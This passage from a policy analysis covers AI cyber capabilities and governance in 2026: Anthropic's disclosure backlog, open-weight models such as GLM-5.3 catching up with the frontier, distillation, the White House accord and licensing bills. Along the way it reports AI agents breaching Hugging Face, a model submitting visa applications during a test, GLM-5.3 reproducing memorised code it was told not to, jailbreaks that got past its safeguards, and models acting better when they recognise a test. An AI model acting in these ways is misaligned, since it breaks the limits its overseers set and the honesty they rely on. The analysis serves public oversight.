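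The record is much weaker for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces the company's running totals, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
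| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

These figures cover flaws of every severity and all Claude models, including ones anybody could buy. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and Anthropic probably misses some fixes. In other ways, the figures overstate the project's benefit. A patch does no good until people install it, and the security company VulnCheck found several flaws that someone had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them. In one case, another firm had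 found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) said in June that there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without the details. Ordinary delays explain much of the shortfall. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch, human reviewers can check only so many reports, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Withholding details until a flaw is fixed is also standard practice, because publishing them would help attackers, but it leaves Anthropic as the main source on whether its own project is working.

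The delay therefore helped organisations that could repair their own code quickly the most. For open-source software, 532 of the 629 known patches came after 22 May, when GPT-5.5 was already on general release. Most of them probably also came after the general release of Fable 5. If those patches were in time, it was largely because the filters on the public models worked or because attackers were slow.

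### Who chose the recipients

Anthropic picked the first partners itself. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and the company later acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were poorly represented among them. Two of the eleven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their competitors had reason to resent the choice. The June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people, who had no part in deciding which companies could look for the flaws first.

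Foreign governments had little influence either. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that Australia's central bank was working with other agencies to assess what the model meant for the financial system. After the export controls, the US government also helped decide who got access. On 26 June it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad.

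Open-source maintainers could apply for access under a separate programme, but they had no say in how many flaws Anthropic would look for in their code or how quickly it would report them. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work. In October, it expanded its own application scheme to three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

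## The open-weight releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies published the weights of models that could carry out long stretches of a simulated cyberattack without help. The models were Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. By then, several organisations were trying to measure how much time defenders could expect.

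### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June. For each, it looked for earlier closed models that did about equally well and counted the months between the release dates. It concluded that leading open models trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

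Most of the evidence came from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering. Of these, 18 needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight required more experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

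AISI also ran the models in simulated networks, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model can stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

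The open models were also much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For $1,000, someone could make 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro. Extra runs don't help much if a model gets stuck in the same place every time, but GLM-5.2 was also cheaper on tasks that it and Opus 4.6 always solved, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs the weights on other hardware may pay more or less.

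AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers, such as biology. The evidence that the lag has narrowed is weaker than the evidence that it exists, because AISI did the 2025 testing internally, the 2026 figure rests on two models, and the two ranges overlap. The open models caught up with the closed models of February, but that did not show that open developers could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

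### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that, on its index of general capability, the best open models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. In October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, by contrast, was further behind in general capability than in cybersecurity.

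| Who measured | What | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, January to May | 4 months on average |
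| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | Best available, October | 6 to 7 months |

These results can all be right. Each organisation uses its own tasks, and a model trained mainly on code will look closer to the frontier in some tests than in others. The lag also depends on when it is measured. If an open model matches a four-month-old closed model on the day it comes out, and no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months even though no developer has slowed down. AISI and CAISI count from an open model's release date, when the lag is shortest, while an average over several months includes some of the time between open releases.

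Closed models also improve in jumps. An open model that falls slightly short of a closed model from April may have to be compared with one from February, so a small difference in skill can add two months to the lag.

Epoch's scores show how rough the conversion from skill to time is. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored about 152, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159. The best estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 150 and 158, so both fall inside that range. (Some of the uncertainty probably moves all the scores together, which would make the ranking more reliable than the range suggests.)

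For planning purposes, the lag is several months and probably less than a year. Between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers fixed about three Anthropic-reported flaws per day. At that rate, they would fix 360 to 640 flaws in four to seven months, out of the more than 5,000 that Anthropic had reported.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24% but far behind the leading American models.

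Kimi K3, which launched 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, finished the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. By July, the best closed models were finishing it in six or seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten runs still matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. But ten runs are too few to establish the true success rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. In a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

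The evaluators called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Their finding on safeguards was clearer. Nothing stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber work during the tests.

The assessment appeared four days before the planned release of the weights, but neither institute had any authority over Moonshot. The weights were public by mid-August.

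The security research company Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any scenario in Irregular's suite of long, multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model had done so by the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed early in 2026, which again suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by around half a year. In open-ended research on real targets, Kimi K3 made some progress but produced no verified result. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over a long operation.

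### Z.AI delays its weights

On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company wanted time to test it and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

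Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.AI must have expected some ability, though, because it had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

No Western pledge explains the delay. Z.AI never joined the White House commitments, and although it signed the ones made in Seoul, it had not published the safety framework it promised there. It still chose to hold back a finished product in a very competitive market. An outsider judging developers by their published policies would not have predicted this delay or the one Anthropic announced in November.

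The weights came out on schedule or slightly early. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates their release to 25 August, three days before the deadline, while Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August. The wait therefore lasted at most two weeks.

Z.AI added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the refusal training is included in the weights, and someone who downloads them can undo it. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

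Repairs to other people's software last longer than temporary guardrails. Z.AI said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Patching one serious flaw takes about two weeks, the length of the partners' early access, so those who started on the first day could have fixed some of what they found. The scheme resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but set a fixed date for releasing the model to everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

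The model is now widely distributed. Its Hugging Face page records 410,074 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions. Many of those downloads will be repeats by the same users. Cornelißen gives a minimum size of 217 GB, which is too large for an ordinary laptop, but an attacker with some money can rent suitable machines.

### Independent tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 refused none of the thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), and Anthropic found that it came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026).

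Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and if Anthropic is right, anybody could download a roughly comparable one less than five months later. That gap is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, so the jump in April did not delay open developers for long. Newer closed models were still ahead. On the cyber benchmarks Z.AI itself reported, GLM-5.3 led Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only at finding flaws, and only by about a percentage point.

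That narrow lead may not mean much. Z.AI labels its column for Fable 5 "w/ fallback", so a weaker model may have answered some of the questions. The benchmark also uses known flaws, which a model may have seen in training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorised code. In separate tests, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did so. A model that answers correctly from memory may do worse on software it has never seen.

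Z.AI doesn't seem to have inflated its figures. Only one cyber benchmark appears in both its model card and the joint British and American assessment, and the two report almost identical scores on it for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and gains if customers think open models are dangerous. But their finding is consistent with Irregular's test, in which the model refused nothing.

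### Distillation as a way to catch up

American companies and officials attribute part of this speed to distillation. A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many prompts, keeping the good answers and training its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student would give the rival's answer. The student's developer saves money because the rival has already paid for the trial and error that led to good answers.

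The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. That volume need not look unusual for a busy customer, so a company has to detect patterns across many accounts. Anthropic did not name Z.AI in its accusation. The security company Graphistry later suggested that GLM-5.2 had been distilled from American models, and Z.AI did not comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

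People disagree about how far distillation can take a developer. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cyber skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. Kimi K3 fits the memorandum's description better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why the model did so much worse on the hardest exploit tasks. This is plausible because a distilled model can learn only from the answers the original gives, and closed models often refuse dangerous requests.

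GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. Z.AI used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from examples. It announced the two models two months apart. Practice on hacking tasks that a computer can score doesn't require a rival's answers, though it takes computing power, which American chip controls make scarcer in China. Z.AI may also have used distilled data, but if its account of the training is roughly right, blocking distillation completely would lengthen the lag by an unknown amount without stopping developers from catching up.

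### The case for openness

Hugging Face is the best example of how an open model can help defenders. After OpenAI's models attacked the company, its staff tried to investigate with American frontier models, but the models' guardrails blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. A closed model's filters often can't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, and a victim in the middle of an incident has no time to apply for special access.

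eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that security teams may not be allowed to send logs and reports of unfixed flaws to another company. They can run an open model on their own machines, but they then have to provide their own access controls and monitoring. AISI adds that an open model's provider can't alter or withdraw it once someone depends on it, and that some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

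Cost affects who can defend themselves. Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos Preview, and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few closed companies. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic had chosen its first partners itself. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

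Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further, arguing that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated and says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The repair figures from Project Glasswing support him, at least for software that volunteers maintain. Delangue may well be right about well-staffed companies such as Hugging Face.

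The Next Web reports that universal jailbreaks also work on two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of them. But Google and xAI can still patch their models, while Z.AI can't patch copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

Vetted access could give defenders many of the benefits of open weights without giving attackers the weights, if approval were fast and small and foreign teams were eligible. It would not help defenders who can't send their data outside their organization, and it would leave defenders dependent on the developer's judgement. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already do, and weakens as models approach the frontier.

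### The House chairs' report

The popularity of Chinese open models has become a political issue in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of them (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

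They recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. If Congress adopted the ban, it would be enforceable, because a contractor that broke it could lose government business. It might well reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, which is the chairs' concern.

The bar would do almost nothing about proliferation, because it would apply only to companies that want federal contracts or run sensitive infrastructure. People planning an attack could still download GLM-5.3. Stronger American open models could make the problem worse, since their weights would spread as easily as those of Chinese models. But their developers are subject to American law, so Congress could require a review before they published the weights.

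## The White House Accord of September 2026 and the bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had not required anyone to review a frontier model before its release. The federal government relied instead on a new set of promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a short agreement at the White House in which the companies promised to control and audit their own models.

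The agreement has two names. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in a Truth Social post, and Basu (2026) uses that name in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. "Super intelligence" has no technical meaning here. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

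### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. (xAI is part of SpaceX, so later statements list SpaceX instead.) Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 pledges, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

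1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
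4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the staff and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but committed to them regardless.

Under the accord, companies "should implement" the four layers. Some press reports changed "should" to "must", which makes the commitment look firmer than it is. The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and makes no one responsible for enforcing it. It also gives the government no right to review models and doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

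The third layer is the most promising, because none of the 2023 pledges required a company to hire an auditor. But the auditor judges whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Responsible Care's certification had much the same weakness, because it covered management systems but not emissions.

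Even so, an audit could change how a company behaves. Directors would find it awkward to ignore an outside expert's written warning, especially if it might later come out in a lawsuit. An auditor may also notice mistakes that the company would be glad to correct. But an audit raises *p*, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, only for the people who see the report, and customers and rivals can't react to it if it stays with the board.

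The four layers are also aimed mainly at models that misbehave, understandably so after a summer when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and both Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. None of the layers covers protecting weights from theft or holding back an open release. The accord is therefore narrower on theft than the 2023 pledges, which included the security of unreleased weights.

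### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports his explanation that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. His point has some merit, since developers know their own systems best, but it is an odd defence of an agreement whose third layer depends on outsiders getting into those models.

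Trump expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who use AI for harm. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. The agencies he named could arrest an attacker after the fact, but that would not take a dangerous model out of circulation.

Among the signatories, Huang supported the accord by arguing that safety and innovation don't conflict, because customers have to trust a technology before they will use it. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a beginning, and Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’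 executive order and industry accord*).

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race would reduce the risks. He reasoned that developers make unsafe decisions under competitive pressure while the public bears the harm. Responsible Care had the same problem with pollution, and the accord does not change who bears the harm.

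### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October and began work with a 120-day deadline.

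The task force soon took a more regulatory tone than the accord. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action. Incident reports would improve detection if companies send them. The warning is harder to assess because the accord gives the task force no way to punish a company.

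On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A staff team that watches over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
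| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards that the controls have to meet |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of independent directors to review compliance (an aim only) |

Reports differ on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Stan calls the pledges voluntary. They are voluntary in that a company can miss a deadline without legal penalty.

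Deadlines can still help, because the Seoul commitments showed that a public deadline encourages companies to act when they have a reputation to protect. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31, but it will be harder to tell whether a new internal team has any influence. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

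By early December, the accord had produced a timetable but little evidence of changed conduct. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a partial step towards the third layer, but it had committed to this unilaterally, so the step is hard to attribute to the accord.

### A separate review before release

The government also has a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, which began on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The draft allowed 90 days for a review, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

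The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can then offer the government access before release, but doesn't have to. *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance.

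In early August the administration presented the resulting framework to a handful of companies and decided not to publish it, so most of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access even for the company's own employees.

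Those limits could be valuable because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a review that covered only customer use would miss the danger during that time. But companies submit a model near the end of development, so the limits would take effect late.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan notes that this would leave out the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also leave out American open-weight models, whose developers the government can easily reach. Some of these developers are unhappy about being left out, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

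The result is nearly the opposite of what is needed to limit proliferation, because a developer can still fix a closed model after launch but can't recall published weights.

Developers may also feel pressure to take part in a voluntary review. Ten days after the June order, the government imposed the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline. A developer might submit its next model to avoid similar treatment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That seems too strong for a scheme that companies can decline, but he has a point about secrecy. If officials do put pressure on a company, outsiders cannot check whether they applied the same standard to its rivals.

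Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected to the secrecy for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know what they contain. Keeping the test questions secret would be reasonable, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what happens when a model fails.

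### Bills that would bind developers

Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord, and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had made the House's earlier policy report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". There were still many proposals, which differed mainly in what the government could do before a release.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board, give it access to models 45 days before release and set deadlines for reporting incidents. Senator Ted Cruz objected to the bill. The most important change from the June scheme is that developers would have to provide access. The extra 15 days matter less. British and American evaluators published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, so 45 days should be enough to test cyber skills fairly thoroughly, though perhaps not to detect subtler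 problems, such as a model behaving better when it recognises a test.

To contain a dangerous open-weight model, a board would need not only access but also the authority to refuse permission for its release, or a quick route to a court that could, and it would have to act within the 45 days. A rule tied to release also needs to count major updates, such as the newer version of Mythos Preview, as releases.

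Senator John Kennedy has proposed a kill-switch bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected to it. A kill switch shuts down an AI system that has become dangerous. It works on a model that is already running, so it solves a different problem from a review before release. It could be very useful against an agent that escapes from a test on its developer's own servers, but it would be nearly useless against downloaded weights, because whoever runs a copy can remove the switch or never connect it.

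Anthropic confidentially circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, possibly including stricter ones. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

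Unlike the accord, the draft would let an independent judge stop a release. Requiring a court's decision would also protect companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But the standard of proof would be hard to meet. GLM-5.3 made it easier for many people to carry out cyberattacks, but on the day Z.AI published the weights, it would have been hard to name a catastrophe that was about to happen. Most steps in the spread of a dangerous capability are similar, in that each release adds some risk but none is obviously the one a court should stop.

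Other proposals are less specific about when the government could intervene. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act in June. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from the same week that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Trahan also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian leadership. She argued that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than inside the national security apparatus.

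OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week in June. One of its ideas was "reverse federalism", which *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains as turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones. By December Microsoft wanted to go further. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release, and for a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator.

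### Who has to prove what

A licence would reverse the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft. The developer would have to persuade an authority that a model was safe enough to release, and couldn't release it if the authority remained unsure. This matters because tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so many cases will be uncertain, and whoever bears the burden of proof will tend to lose them.

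A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to put the burden on the developer. Let *q* be the probability that a model is too dangerous to release, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it is actually safe. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *qH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*. Blocking is better when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

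If releasing a dangerous model would do as much harm as blocking a safe one, an authority should block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it would do 99 times as much, to 1%. A court looking for proof of imminent catastrophe would probably allow the release of a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, while a licensing authority could refuse it.

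*H* is larger for an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw or repair it, so the threshold should be lower. *C* isn't trivial for open models either, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 showed. But the calculation suggests that the case for licensing is strongest for open releases of very capable models and much weaker for ordinary updates to closed ones.

A licensing law would also apply to developers that never signed the accord. Under the accord, an American company could avoid all four layers by not signing, but a licensing law would make it illegal for that company to release a covered model without permission.

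### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing worry about who would control it. Large developers can afford lawyers and safety teams, so a costly application may be less of a burden for them than for a start-up, and they are also the companies that officials consult. Only a handful of firms attended the August briefing, and smaller laboratories already fear that the voluntary scheme will entrench the leaders. Microsoft wants governments to draw on industry's expertise from the start of implementation while keeping authority over the requirements. Governments need that expertise, but working closely with industry can also lead a regulator to see problems the way the industry does.

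A government can also misuse its power to license models. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's political movement, and an administration that dislikes a company could delay its models while approving a rival's. The law could reduce this risk by requiring published standards, written reasons for decisions and quick court appeals. Small developers would be harder to protect, though a high capability threshold would exempt nearly all of them at first. More of them would cross it as the technology got cheaper, and the legislature would have to decide whether the danger had fallen along with the cost.

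Delay is a more straightforward drawback. Patients, programmers and security teams all lose something when a useful model arrives late, and safe models wait as long as dangerous ones. The authority could also become a bottleneck if it had too few skilled staff, since AI companies pay very well and release models often. A fixed deadline would help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the authority misses it. Automatic approval would let models through unreviewed whenever the authority was overwhelmed, but without it a backlog could halt releases across the industry even if no model had been found unsafe.

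If every American model waited 45 days and foreign models didn't, the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in cyber ability could shrink to about 2.5 to 5.5 months. That would be a real commercial loss for American companies. They might not lose their technical lead, because they could continue research during the review unless the rules restricted their use of the model, as the August framework reportedly does. The wait would also slow any competitor that relies on distilling public American models.

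The objection about foreign models is more serious when it concerns safety. An American licensing requirement would not have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3, and a ban on downloading it would be very hard to enforce against someone already planning a crime. If the most capable open-weight models continue to come from China, licensing American releases would not stop the main way dangerous capabilities spread. It could still prevent an American company from publishing a model more dangerous than GLM-5.3, which is worth doing while American models are ahead.

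These objections are strong against licensing every AI model, but weaker against licensing a few open releases a year. A narrow law would affect competition less and need fewer officials, but it would do less about dangers that arise inside a company before release. Its passage would depend on the next Congress, which Democrats will lead, and on a president who opposes new rules.

### The Dumfries House Principles

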